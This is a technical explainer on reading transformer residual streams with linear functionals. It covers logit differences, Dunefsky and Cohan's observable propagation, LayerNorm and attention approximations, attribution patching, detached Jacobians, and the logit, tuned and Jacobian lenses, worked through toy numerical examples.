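# Linear functionals on the residual stream as representations of tasks in transformers

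## What is a linear functional on the residual stream, and in what sense can it represent a task?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each word or piece of a word in a text, it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer to predict what comes next. This running vector is called the residual stream. A linear functional on the residual stream turns the vector into a single number by multiplying each entry by a fixed weight and adding up the products. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, use these functionals to represent tasks. One functional may track how strongly a model prefers "she" to "he" as the next word, another whether a statement is true, and another which of several exercises the prompt has set. Functionals are useful because people can't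 make sense of a list of several thousand numbers but may be able to interpret one number on a known scale. How much of a task that number can capture depends on where in the network it is read and on what one means by a task.

### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A space before a word can change how it is split. For example, "Ralph" with a space in front can be one token, while "Ralph" without the space splits into "R" and "alph". For each token, the model looks up a vector in an embedding matrix. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, one for each position in the text. They have from hundreds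 of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer then does two things, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and adds the result of each to the stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

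At any depth, the vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that computes nothing itself. Layers "write" to it by adding vectors and "read" from it by multiplying it with their own matrices, and what one layer writes stays there unless another cancels it. The individual entries of the vector have no special meaning because, leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Weighted sums of the entries are of interest because they keep their values under such a rotation if the weights are rotated too.

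Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer has several heads, and what a head adds at position i is

Σ_j a_ij · W_OV x_j,

a weighted average over the positions j up to and including i. Two separate pieces of machinery produce it. The QK circuit (query and key) compares the vector at i with the vector at each j and sets the weights a_ij, that is, which tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit (output and value) is the matrix W_OV, which fixes what the head copies from a token once it attends there. In "Mary said that", a head at "that" might put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy across something that favours "she". The OV part is linear in x_j. The QK part is not, because the weights depend on the vectors themselves and pass through a softmax, the function that turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

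The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, typically producing four times as many values as the stream has entries. It then applies a non-linear function to each value, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width.

The model normalises the vector before each of these steps and once more at the end. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Neither operation is linear, because the divisor depends on the vector, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. Much of the work on functionals treats the divisor as a constant, which reduces normalisation to a fixed linear map plus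 a constant that can be folded into the next matrix.

The last step applies the unembedding matrix, which has one vector u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. If h is the final residual vector after normalisation, the logit, or score, of token t is u_t·h (some models add a constant for each token). A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Some recent models keep more than one vector per position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters whose stream consists of several parallel vectors, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four. Before each layer, the model computes weights from the stream and uses them to combine the vectors into one input. After the layer, it uses further weights to spread the output over the vectors again. One can still define a functional on all the vectors together, with a weight for every entry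 of each, but Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single vector per position and do not transfer directly. In their own model, which has 781 million parameters and four parallel vectors, they set two vectors to zero and then restored one of them. Depending on the pair, restoring one undid between 58 and 84 per cent of the change in the model's predictions, averaged over layers. The vectors overlap heavily, though unevenly, in the information they hold, and a functional on one of them may miss information held in the others.

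### The functional and the logit difference

A linear functional on vectors of length d is a function f for which f(αh + βk) = αf(h) + βf(k). Every such function has the form

f(h) = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

for some fixed weights w. A change in h at right angles to w leaves the value where it was, so with 4,096 entries there are 4,095 independent directions in which an activation can move without the functional registering anything. Computer code stores w and h as arrays of the same length, which tempts people to treat them as the same kind of thing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, insist on the difference: if one re-expresses every activation h as Ah, with A an invertible matrix, a vector v that one adds to activations becomes Av, while the weights w of a functional must become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the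 same readings.

The case in which a functional has an exact meaning is the comparison of two possible next tokens, a and b. By the softmax,

log P(a) = u_a·h − log Z

log P(b) = u_b·h − log Z

where Z is the sum of exp(u_t·h) over the whole vocabulary. Z is a complicated non-linear function of h, but it is the same number in both lines. Subtract, and it disappears:

log [P(a)/P(b)] = (u_a − u_b)·h

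The right-hand side is a linear functional with weights u_a − u_b. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling models through their attention layers, and the appendix to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) show the same cancellation step by step. The cancellation requires two tokens, because the log-probability of a single token still contains Z and is not linear in h. A single logit is linear in h, but it does not determine the token's probability, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

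Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, with u_she = (1, 0.5), u_he = (−1, 0.5) and h = (0.8, 0.3). The logit of "she" is 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95 and that of "he" is −0.8 + 0.15 = −0.65. The functional is u_she − u_he = (2, 0) and its value is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Since e^1.6 is about 4.95, the model assigns "she" about 4.95 times the probability of "he". The second coordinate of h contributes equally to both logits, so changing it does not change the functional's value.

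Interpretability researchers had long used logit differences to measure results in experiments, and Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) made such measures an object of study. They call any linear functional on the logits an observable and use it to represent a task. The pronoun observable has a 1 for "she", a −1 for "he" and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by the transposed unembedding matrix gives the weights u_she − u_he on h. An observable can involve more than two tokens, for example by comparing a set of feminine words with a set of masculine ones. The result is still linear, but it is a weighted sum of log-probabilities rather than a simple ratio, and its weights must sum to zero for the log Z terms to cancel. Their method of carrying an observable back into earlier layers is called observable propagation.

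### What the number can stand for

The pronoun functional is an output functional, meaning that it measures the model's preference between possible answers, but it leaves out all the other answers. Suppose we add a third token to the toy case, "the", with u_the = (0, 10). Its logit is 3, and the probabilities are roughly 0.87 for "the", 0.11 for "she" and 0.02 for "he". The functional's value is still 1.6 and the ratio is still 4.95, but the probability that the model produces either pronoun is now only about 0.13. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the general form: when the logits shift slightly, the effect on the predicted distribution is a sum over pairs of tokens, with each pair weighted in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. A large shift between two improbable tokens therefore barely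 changes what the model will output, so reports of a logit difference should include the two tokens' combined probability.

An output functional also does not specify the question. The same weights (2, 0) apply after "Mary said that", where a name settles the pronoun, and after "The nurse said that", where a stereotype may settle it. Most people would call these different tasks. The functional provides a scale for scoring the outcome, and the set of prompts has to define the rest of the task.

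A functional may instead indicate which task is in force, regardless of the answer. This report calls such a functional a task-identity probe. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives an example that separates information about the task from information about the answer, although its method subtracts scores over the whole vocabulary and fits no functional. The example uses the prompts "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is". At the token "Japan", both prompts lead to the same next token, "is". Converting the two stream vectors at that position into vocabulary scores and subtracting one set from the other cancels this shared prediction. The remaining vocabulary is about places on one side and money on the other, which shows the relation that each prompt asks about. One token later, at "is", the same subtraction gives "Tokyo, London, Paris, Beijing" against "yen, dollar, yuan",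 which shows the kind of answer that each relation calls for.

The example also shows how easily one may confuse the two. The functional u_Tokyo − u_yen looks like an output functional, and it is one, but since the two tokens answer different questions its sign mostly reveals which question the prompt asked. To learn whether the model has the right capital one would compare "Tokyo" with "Paris". A good task-identity probe has the opposite blind spot: it should read the same for Japan and for France, and so it cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. (The task vectors of in-context learning, which researchers extract from prompts with worked examples and insert into other prompts, also concern the task in force, but they are vectors to add and not functionals.)

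A linear functional can also read an intermediate quantity that the model needs to get from the task to the answer. The best-known case is a small GPT-style model trained on records of the board game Othello, whose task is to predict the next move. Knowing the board position helps with this, but the input contains only the list of moves. As Lee and colleagues recount, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg fitted functionals in 2023 to read the colour of a stone from the residual stream and got 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When they instead fitted functionals to read whether a stone was "mine" or "yours", from the standpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth layer. A stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, and no weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" can express that condition. So a functional may fail only because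 the researcher chose the wrong quantity for it to read.

A linear readout of one Othello square leaves out the other sixty-three squares, the rule that turns a position into legal moves, and the move itself. It also does not show that the model uses that square's state. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a quantity has become linearly readable in the stream from the claim that later computation uses it, and a successful readout supports only the claim of readability.

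None of these functionals specifies an algorithm. Suppose that u_7 − u_8 is positive after "3 + 4 =". A model that has memorised the sum and a model that carries out addition can produce the same value, on this prompt and on every prompt in a test set. An algorithm is a sequence of steps with interdependent intermediate results, and a single number at a single point can represent at most one of those results. A functional can defensibly be said to represent a task only in the sense that it defines a quantity that matters to the task, which lets researchers study what raises or lowers that quantity.

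### The linear representation hypothesis

The architecture guarantees that an output functional on the last vector is linear, but for the other two uses, linearity is an empirical assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. In the version popular since 2022, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that they do not all mean the same thing by it. The strong form, that all features are linear directions, has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are linear directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't one does not contradict it. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the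 model, place in the network, feature and data for each claim. Yao and colleagues approach the hypothesis mathematically and reach a similar conclusion, treating it as a family of claims, some about functionals that read activations and others about vectors added to them.

### How much linearity comes for free

Part of the hypothesis's appeal comes from the architecture. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", which was a good description of the models they studied. Those models had at most two layers, with attention and no MLPs, and the analysis ignored normalisation. If the attention weights of such a model are held fixed at their recorded values, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. In an ordinary transformer, about two thirds of the parameters are in MLPs, which remain nonlinear even when the attention weights are fixed.

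In a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. It is a sum of layer outputs, but he observes that the hidden state of a network without residual connections is too, if one gives the latest layer a weight of one and all earlier layers a weight of zero. Being such a sum therefore implies very little. People want linearity to let them predict that adding a vector v to the stream at layer q will change the vector at a later layer by v, or at least by some simple function of v. This prediction fails because every layer after q receives a different input, and the MLPs, normalisation and attention weights all respond to it non-linearly.

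Extending the toy case shows this. Suppose the vector one layer before the end is (0.8, 0.3), normalisation is ignored, and the last MLP has a single neuron that outputs zero until the first coordinate exceeds 1, then subtracts four times the excess from that coordinate. Without intervention, the neuron outputs zero and the pronoun functional has a final value of 1.6. Adding (0.1, 0), a small push towards "she", raises that value to 1.8. Adding (0.4, 0) instead raises the first coordinate to 1.2, so the neuron subtracts 0.8 from it, leaving 0.4. The functional's final value is then 0.8, half of what it was without the push.

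Hewitt acknowledges that adding vectors to the stream often works. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that handle such additions well, and he asks researchers to justify their methods by measured results rather than by appeal to the architecture. The architecture does guarantee that, at the last step, log-probabilities are linear in h up to the shared term log Z.

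Lee and colleagues note that the main theoretical arguments for linear representations cover only the final layer, because they start from the softmax formula. But the experiments they survey, on sentiment, political outlook, truthfulness and much else, tend to find the clearest linear readings and the most effective interventions in the middle layers. There is no settled explanation for this mismatch between theory and experiment.

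## How can a contrast between output tokens be carried back to earlier layers?

The pronoun functional u_she − u_he has an exact meaning only at the last residual vector, after the final layer. Finding where the preference for "she" arose requires a functional on an earlier vector, such as the one at the token "Mary" halfway through the network. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2024) derives such functionals from the model's weights. The method starts from a contrast between output tokens and carries it backwards one component at a time. At each step, it looks for weights on the component's input that give the same value as the current weights on its output. The new weights are exact when the component is a matrix. For the rest of a transformer they are approximate, and the error depends on the input, the component and the size of the predicted change.

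### Observables

Observables are functionals on the logits, so one can build them from e_t, the list that has a 1 at token t and zeros everywhere else. The pronoun observable is n = e_she − e_he, and its counterpart for object pronouns is e_her − e_him. Dunefsky and Cohan also use an observable that sums over several tokens, to measure stereotypes about occupations:

n_bias = (e_nurse + e_teacher + e_secretary) − (e_programmer + e_engineer + e_doctor)

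Its weights sum to zero, so log Z cancels, and its value is

log [ P(nurse) P(teacher) P(secretary) / ( P(programmer) P(engineer) P(doctor) ) ]

Because the probabilities multiply, this value differs from the odds that the next word comes from the first list rather than the second. If "secretary" becomes a thousand times less probable and the probabilities of the other five words stay the same, the value falls by about 6.9, however improbable "secretary" already was. Computing the odds would require the logarithm of a sum of probabilities, which is not linear in the logits.

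The tokens do not have to name the property of interest. For example, Dunefsky and Cohan distinguish Python code from C code by comparing a closing bracket plus colon, which ends the first line of a Python function, with a closing bracket plus opening brace, which ends the first line of a C function.

### Pulling a functional back through a matrix

Suppose a component computes f(x) = Wx for some matrix W. Then

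n·(Wx) = nᵀWx = (Wᵀn)ᵀx = (Wᵀn)·x

Measuring a component's output Wx with weights n gives the same number as measuring its input x with weights Wᵀn, for every x. The weights Wᵀn are called the pullback of n, and computing them takes one multiplication by the transposed matrix and no data. If the component also adds a constant vector b, the output measurement shifts by n·b for every input, and the pullback weights stay the same.

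The first matrix on the way back is the unembedding, W_U. Pulling the contrast back through it gives u_she − u_he, which is (2, 0) in the toy case.

An attention head comes next. For each source position j it adds a_ij W_OV x_j to the stream at position i. If one treats the attention weight a_ij as a fixed number and leaves the final normalisation aside, the direct effect on the observable is

n·W_U(a_ij W_OV x_j) = a_ij [(W_U W_OV)ᵀn]·x_j

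"Direct" here means that the head's output reaches the unembedding through the residual stream without any later layer processing it. The weights (W_U W_OV)ᵀn define a functional on the source token's vector.

Suppose the toy model has a head whose OV matrix swaps the two coordinates. The transpose of a swap is the same swap, so the functional (2, 0) at the output becomes (0, 2) at the source. If the source token has the vector x = (3, 1) and the head attends to it with weight 0.5, the head contributes 0.5 × (0 × 3 + 2 × 1) = 1 to the logit difference. Running the head forwards gives the same result. The head writes 0.5 × (1, 3) = (0.5, 1.5), and applying the output functional (2, 0) to that vector gives 1. This contribution multiplies the odds of "she" against "he" by about 2.7.

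The head uses only the second coordinate, so the 3 in the first coordinate has no effect on this contribution. Applying the output functional (2, 0) unchanged at the source token would give 6 instead of the correct value, 2.

A later head can also read what an earlier head has written. If the earlier head has matrix W_OV and the later one W′_OV, the functional on the earlier head's source is (W_U W′_OV W_OV)ᵀn. Suppose the later head is the swapping head, and the earlier one copies the first coordinate of its source into the second and writes zero in the first. The transpose of the copying matrix turns (0, 2) into (2, 0). With a source vector of (4, 7) and attention weights of 0.5 at both heads, the chain contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2 to the logit difference. The functional at the start of this chain happens to have the same weights as the final one, (2, 0), but the functional between them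 has weights (0, 2).

### The algorithm

For a full transformer, Dunefsky and Cohan proceed as follows:

1. Choose an observable n and a path, meaning a list of components from an early layer to the output.
2. Set y = W_Uᵀn. If the model normalises the last vector before the unembedding, as most do, let f be that normalisation and set y to the gradient of n·W_U f(x) at a chosen point x₀.
3. Go through the path from its last component to its first. At an attention head, replace y with W_OVᵀy. At a nonlinear component f, such as an MLP or a normalisation, replace y with the gradient of y·f(x) at a chosen x₀.
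4. After the first component, y is the functional on that component's input.

A gradient can serve as a functional because of the first-order Taylor approximation. Let g(x) = y·f(x). Near x₀,

g(x) ≈ g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀)·(x − x₀)

Only ∇g(x₀)·x varies on the right-hand side, so the gradient gives the weights. The algorithm discards the constants and leaves out the attention weights, which one has to multiply back in to get a contribution on a particular prompt. Its output is therefore better for comparing inputs than for predicting the observable's value on any one of them.

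The algorithm does not determine which path to use, and there are many. GPT-Neo-1.3B, the model in Dunefsky and Cohan's experiments, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, which makes 70,656 chains of two heads even without counting MLPs. They choose among paths with path patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ, for example, in the gender of a name. Then they substitute one component's output from the second run into the input of a single later component and measure how much the observable changes. They keep the k strongest links, extend each backwards by one component, keep the k strongest results, and repeat. This greedy search can miss a path whose final link looks weak. The functional itself needs no labelled data, but choosing its path requires running the model, in some of their experiments on a single pair of prompts. An early head usually affects the output along many paths,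 so the size of its functional on one path does not measure its total importance.

### Where to take the gradient

The choice of x₀ matters, as the toy MLP from the previous section shows. Its one neuron pushes the first coordinate x₁ back down once x₁ exceeds 1. Treating the stream and the MLP as one function, the pronoun functional after the layer is 2x₁ when x₁ is below 1 and 8 − 6x₁ when it is above. Its gradient is (2, 0) at (0.8, 0.3) and (−6, 0) at (1.2, 0.3), so two nearby inputs yield functionals of opposite sign for the same observable, each correct in its own region.

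Dunefsky and Cohan are mainly concerned with saturation, where a component's output responds little to further changes in its input. The gradient there is close to zero and may point in an unrepresentative direction. For an MLP, they therefore take an input x₋ with a male name, on which the MLP's output favours "him", and an input x₊ with a female name, on which it favours "her". The MLP is continuous, so at some point on the straight line between the two inputs its output must favour neither. They find such a point by constrained optimisation and take the gradient there. They reason that the gradient at this decision boundary is more likely to reflect what moves the MLP from one answer to the other.

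Using the gradient at the boundary is a heuristic, which a one-dimensional example can illustrate. If the component is tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and the two inputs are −3 and 3, the output rises by 1.99 between them. The gradient at either input is about 0.01, which predicts a rise of 0.06, while the gradient at the boundary, 0, is 1, which predicts a rise of 6. The boundary gradient reveals that the output depends on the input, but overstates the effect threefold. In more than one dimension, it may estimate a functional's direction well but its strength poorly.

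There may also be more than one boundary. The toy functional is zero at x₁ = 0, where the gradient is (2, 0), and at x₁ = 4/3, where the gradient is (−6, 0), so the result depends on the two starting inputs. The toy MLP's own output, without the stream, never favours "she", so the recipe has no change of sign to use.

### What LayerNorm does to the direction

Carrying a functional back to earlier layers also requires accounting for the normalisation at every layer. Dunefsky and Cohan take the gradient of LayerNorm at x₋ or x₊. They also argue that one can ignore LayerNorm if only the functional's direction matters.

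Leave aside the learned scale and shift, and write P for the projection that subtracts the mean, so that LayerNorm(x) is Px divided by its length. The gradient of n·LayerNorm(x) works out to

(1/‖Px‖) P Q n

where Q is a second projection, which removes from n whatever part of it lies along the centred activation Px. The two projections each remove one direction out of d. If n has only a small component in either, it comes out pointing almost the same way.

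The theorem makes this precise for a random n, drawn from a normal distribution that favours no direction. For d of at least 8, the expected angle between n and the gradient is less than

2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1))

For GPT-Neo-1.3B, whose residual stream has 2,048 entries, the bound is 0.0442 radians, or about 2.5 degrees. The paper's appendix gives the width as 512, but its bound matches a width of 2,048. The proof uses the fact that the squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages 1/d, so a random functional is rarely close to parallel with the activation.

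A functional derived from trained weights is not random, and Dunefsky and Cohan offer the theorem as motivation for their measurements. If the cosine between n and the centred activation is 0.5, a lemma in their proof implies that Q alone turns n by 30 degrees. If the two are parallel, the gradient is zero, because normalisation removes any change in the activation's length. Their measurements nevertheless favour ignoring LayerNorm in the cases they tried. They computed three functionals with and without the LayerNorm gradients, and the cosines between the two versions were 0.9994 for programming languages, 0.9990 for political parties and 0.998 for subject pronouns. The subject pronoun functional, whose path passes through several LayerNorms, differed by an angle of 3.8 degrees.

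The factor 1/‖Px‖ makes the functional shorter when the activation is large. Activation norms in GPT-Neo-1.3B vary widely from layer to layer, so estimating a component's effect requires a typical norm for the prompts in question. The learned scale, which the theorem omits, was nearly the same for all entries in this model, so it also mostly changes the functional's length. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so only Q remains and the bound falls by about half, to 1.3 degrees at the same width. One can then also assume that x is random instead of n.

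### What fixed attention leaves out

A head's contribution is the product a·(y·x), where y is the pulled-back functional, x the source vector and a the attention weight. When x changes, so may a, and the product rule gives two terms:

a y + (y·x) ∇a

Observable propagation accounts for how a change in the source vector affects the value a head moves, but not for how it affects the attention weight. In the toy case, the swapping head attends to the source vector (3, 1) with weight 0.5, which gives a contribution of 1. If the vector's second coordinate rises to 2, the functional predicts that the contribution will double. But if the change also makes the token a worse match for the head's query, and the attention weight drops to 0.2, the contribution falls to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

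Dunefsky and Cohan acknowledge that their method ignores QK circuits, but argue that these only move information around, whereas OV circuits compute with it and so explain why a model favours one token over another. This defence works when it is clear which token the head should attend to. In a sentence that mentions both Mary and John, a head may copy gender equally well from either name. The pronoun then depends on which name the head attends to, but the functional has the same weights in both cases. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, are a standard mechanism of this sort, and Dunefsky and Cohan say that their method cannot handle them. They also suspect that QK effects explain one of their failed predictions. Head 11 in layer 18 had the largest functional of any head for "she" against "he", but path patching showed that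 it had little effect on the output.

The error from treating attention weights as fixed depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that replacing a whole state with the one from another prompt keeps 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights are frozen. When the intervention acts along a learned direction, its effects outside the intended route run largely through the attention weights. A fixed attention pattern is thus a better assumption for naturally occurring differences between prompts than for directions optimised to change the output.

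Dunefsky and Cohan also tested the combined approximation. They measured the gap between a female and a male name along the n_bias functional at layer 6 and added that much to the activation of the male name. This raised the mean value of the observable from −2.95 to −0.55, compared with 5.01 for the female names. The shortfall need not come from nonlinearity, because gender may also affect the output through other directions. But adding twice as much raised the observable to 4.88. The shift grew from 2.4 to 7.8, more than tripling, whereas in a linear model it would have exactly doubled.

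### Attribution patching

Nanda and colleagues had already used gradients of this kind in 2023, to speed up activation patching. In activation patching, one replaces a component's activation a with its value a + δ from another prompt, reruns the rest of the model and records the change in some score M, such as a logit difference. Attribution patching estimates the change from the gradient:

exact effect: M(a + δ) − M(a)

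estimate: ∇M(a)·δ

The gradient is again a functional on the activation, but it covers every path from the component to the output and lets the attention weights vary. Attribution patching only applies the gradient to one difference vector, whereas Dunefsky and Cohan study the gradient itself. Attribution patching is attractive because it estimates the effects of all N components from one backward pass, while exact patching needs a separate intervention for each component on each prompt, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains.

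Researchers have tested how far such gradients can be trusted by comparing their estimates with exact patching. In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. For the connection with the largest estimate, the effect levelled off as the activation moved gradually towards its replacement, so the gradient at the starting point overestimated the full effect.

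Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

½ δᵀHδ + a remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. They compared the curvature of individual neurons with the curvature of the whole network as seen from those neurons. The second was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of the error thus arises in the layers after the component. A functional at an early layer has more such layers ahead of it, and a nearly linear component is no guarantee that its gradient predicts much.

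One proposed check is to compare the quadratic term with the estimate. If their ratio is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the quadratic term as a correction takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. Splitting the replacement into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The theory assumes that M is smooth along the path of the replacement. The toy neuron violates this assumption. At (0.8, 0.3), the gradient predicts that adding (0.4, 0) will raise the pronoun functional by 0.8, but the functional falls by 0.8. The second derivative there is zero, so the ratio is also zero despite the error. Current models mostly use smooth activation functions, but a large enough δ can still carry an activation past a sharp bend that barely affects the derivatives at the starting point.

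A gradient can miss that an attention head would switch to another token, even when the attention weights are allowed to vary. The slope of a softmax weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is tiny when a is near 0 or 1. For example, a token with an attention weight of 0.001 needs its score to rise by about 6.9 to receive half the attention, but a linear estimate from the gradient gives an increase in weight of only 0.007 for that rise.

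*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80 per cent of the total error in the estimates, which suggests that a few exact runs can correct much of it. The errors differ between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the two showed no significant correlation (r = 0.089), and the type of change with the largest positive estimate had a negative exact effect.

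### Exact linearity at one input

A different approach gets rid of the approximation error at a single input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, starts from the observation that the nonlinear operations in many current models have the form A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. RMSNorm is x times one over its root mean square. The Swish activation function is x times sigmoid(x). Attention is a matrix of weights times a linear function of x. If one records the A(x) factors while the model processes a given text x* and then holds them constant, what remains is linear. Golden calls its matrix of derivatives the detached Jacobian, J⁺, and the model's final vector is the sum over input tokens

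y* = Σ_i J⁺_i x*_i

with one matrix for each token's embedding. The relative error was about one in a million at ordinary numerical precision, in models up to Llama 3.3 70B. The later workshop version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, brings it below 10⁻¹³ at double precision. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, does not come close to the output.

Combining this with an observable n gives the weights (W_U J⁺_i)ᵀn, which form a functional on the embedding of token i. The readings from all the tokens add up exactly to the logit difference, so for one prompt, given the frozen factors, they fully account for how much each token contributed.

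The same weights may not work on another prompt. Take Swish at x = 1, where sigmoid(1) is 0.731. Freezing the sigmoid at that value gives the function 0.731x, which is exact at x = 1 but has the wrong slope there. The ordinary gradient therefore does better even for small changes. At x = 1.1 the true value is 0.825, while the frozen function gives 0.804 and the tangent line gives 0.824. At x = −1 the true value is −0.269 and the frozen function gives −0.731. Golden reports a similar problem in the full model, where the detached Jacobian changes greatly within a short distance and has to be recomputed for every sequence. He adds that this may matter less than it seems, because real inputs occupy only the discrete points that correspond to tokens. But the prompts that make up a task are spread over many such points.

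Exactness at a single input is also a weak requirement. A matrix that sends one given vector of length d to another has d² entries but only d equations to satisfy, so countless matrices would do it. Golden's matrix is interesting because it comes from the model's own weights and also reproduces the intermediate layers. Its accuracy to thirteen decimal places adds little. In a pilot test, Golden computed a matrix on "The Golden Gate", applied it to other prompts and blended the result into a middle layer. In three published examples, the models brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. This indicates that the matrix holds some information about the bridge that carries over to new text, but not whether its readings on that text are accurate.

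Any scalar function g can be written as w(x)·x if the weights may vary with x, since w(x) = g(x) x/‖x‖² works for any nonzero x. But if the weights differ between prompts, readings of 1.6 on one and −1.2 on another may differ because of the activations, the weights or both, so the readings have no common scale. A functional that represents a task therefore has to use the same w for every prompt, and it will be somewhat inaccurate on most of them. One can look for a w that is accurate on average, as the Jacobian lens does by averaging gradients over many texts, or take w from one well-chosen point and test its accuracy elsewhere. With the second method, Dunefsky and Cohan obtained an r² of 0.88 between the functional's reading and the model's output for occupational stereotypes on 600 prompts, but only 0.43 for party affiliation on the names of 80 politicians.

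## How do the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses read an intermediate layer?

A researcher who uses the functional u_she − u_he has to know beforehand that the choice of pronoun matters. A lens avoids this by giving every token in the vocabulary its own functional at every layer. The researcher applies all of them to an activation and looks at the highest-scoring tokens. For example, if the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and "spider" ranks near the top halfway through the network, the list contains an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses differ in how they map an activation from a middle layer to the last one, where the model uses the unembedding vectors u_t to compute logits.

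### Three routes to the last layer

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to an intermediate layer, so token t has the same functional, u_t, at every depth. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the top token is the one the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. The method assumes that an intermediate layer already stores each concept along the direction it will have at the output, which is reasonable near the end of the network but often wrong earlier. Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that readings from early layers favour certain tokens whatever the input, and that the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026).

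Their remedy was the tuned lens, which learns a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer l. Both are trained so that A_l h + b_l, once normalised and unembedded, predicts the model's final next-token distribution as closely as possible. The tuned lens thus treats whatever helps predict the output as the layer's content.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. It involves no training towards a target. They compute how a small change in the residual vector at layer l and position t would change the final residual vector at position t′, which gives a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian), and average these matrices:

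J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

The average runs over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, all positions t, and all positions t′ ≥ t. The lens relies on the assumption that one fixed matrix approximates all the later layers reasonably well.

Leaving normalisation aside, the score of token t at layer l is

logit lens: u_t·h

tuned lens: (A_lᵀu_t)·h + u_t·b_l

Jacobian lens: (J_lᵀu_t)·h

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the full J-lens score for a model with RMSNorm. The learned scale merges with u_t, and the remaining divisor depends on the activation but is the same for every token. The divisor therefore does not change how the linear scores rank tokens for a given activation, but it does affect comparisons of a token's score between activations.

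Suppose the later layers, on average, add half of the second coordinate to the first and leave the second unchanged. The pronoun contrast at the output is (2, 0), so the logit lens also uses (2, 0) at the middle layer, while the J-lens uses (2, 1). On the activation (0.1, 1.2), the logit lens gives 0.2, which indicates almost no preference between the pronouns. The J-lens gives 1.4, a stronger preference for "she", because it includes what the later layers will add to the first coordinate.

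### What averaging gains and loses

Because u_t is the same in every context, multiplying it by the averaged matrix gives the average gradient of the token's score across contexts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this to show that J_lᵀu_t is, to first order, the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average. Computing it pulls u_t back through every path, including the effects of changes in the attention weights.

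The J-lens is less accurate on a single text than Golden's detached Jacobian, but its weights stay the same on every text. Gurnee and colleagues also average because the gradient on a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the way it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging over many unrelated texts should leave mostly the general tendency.

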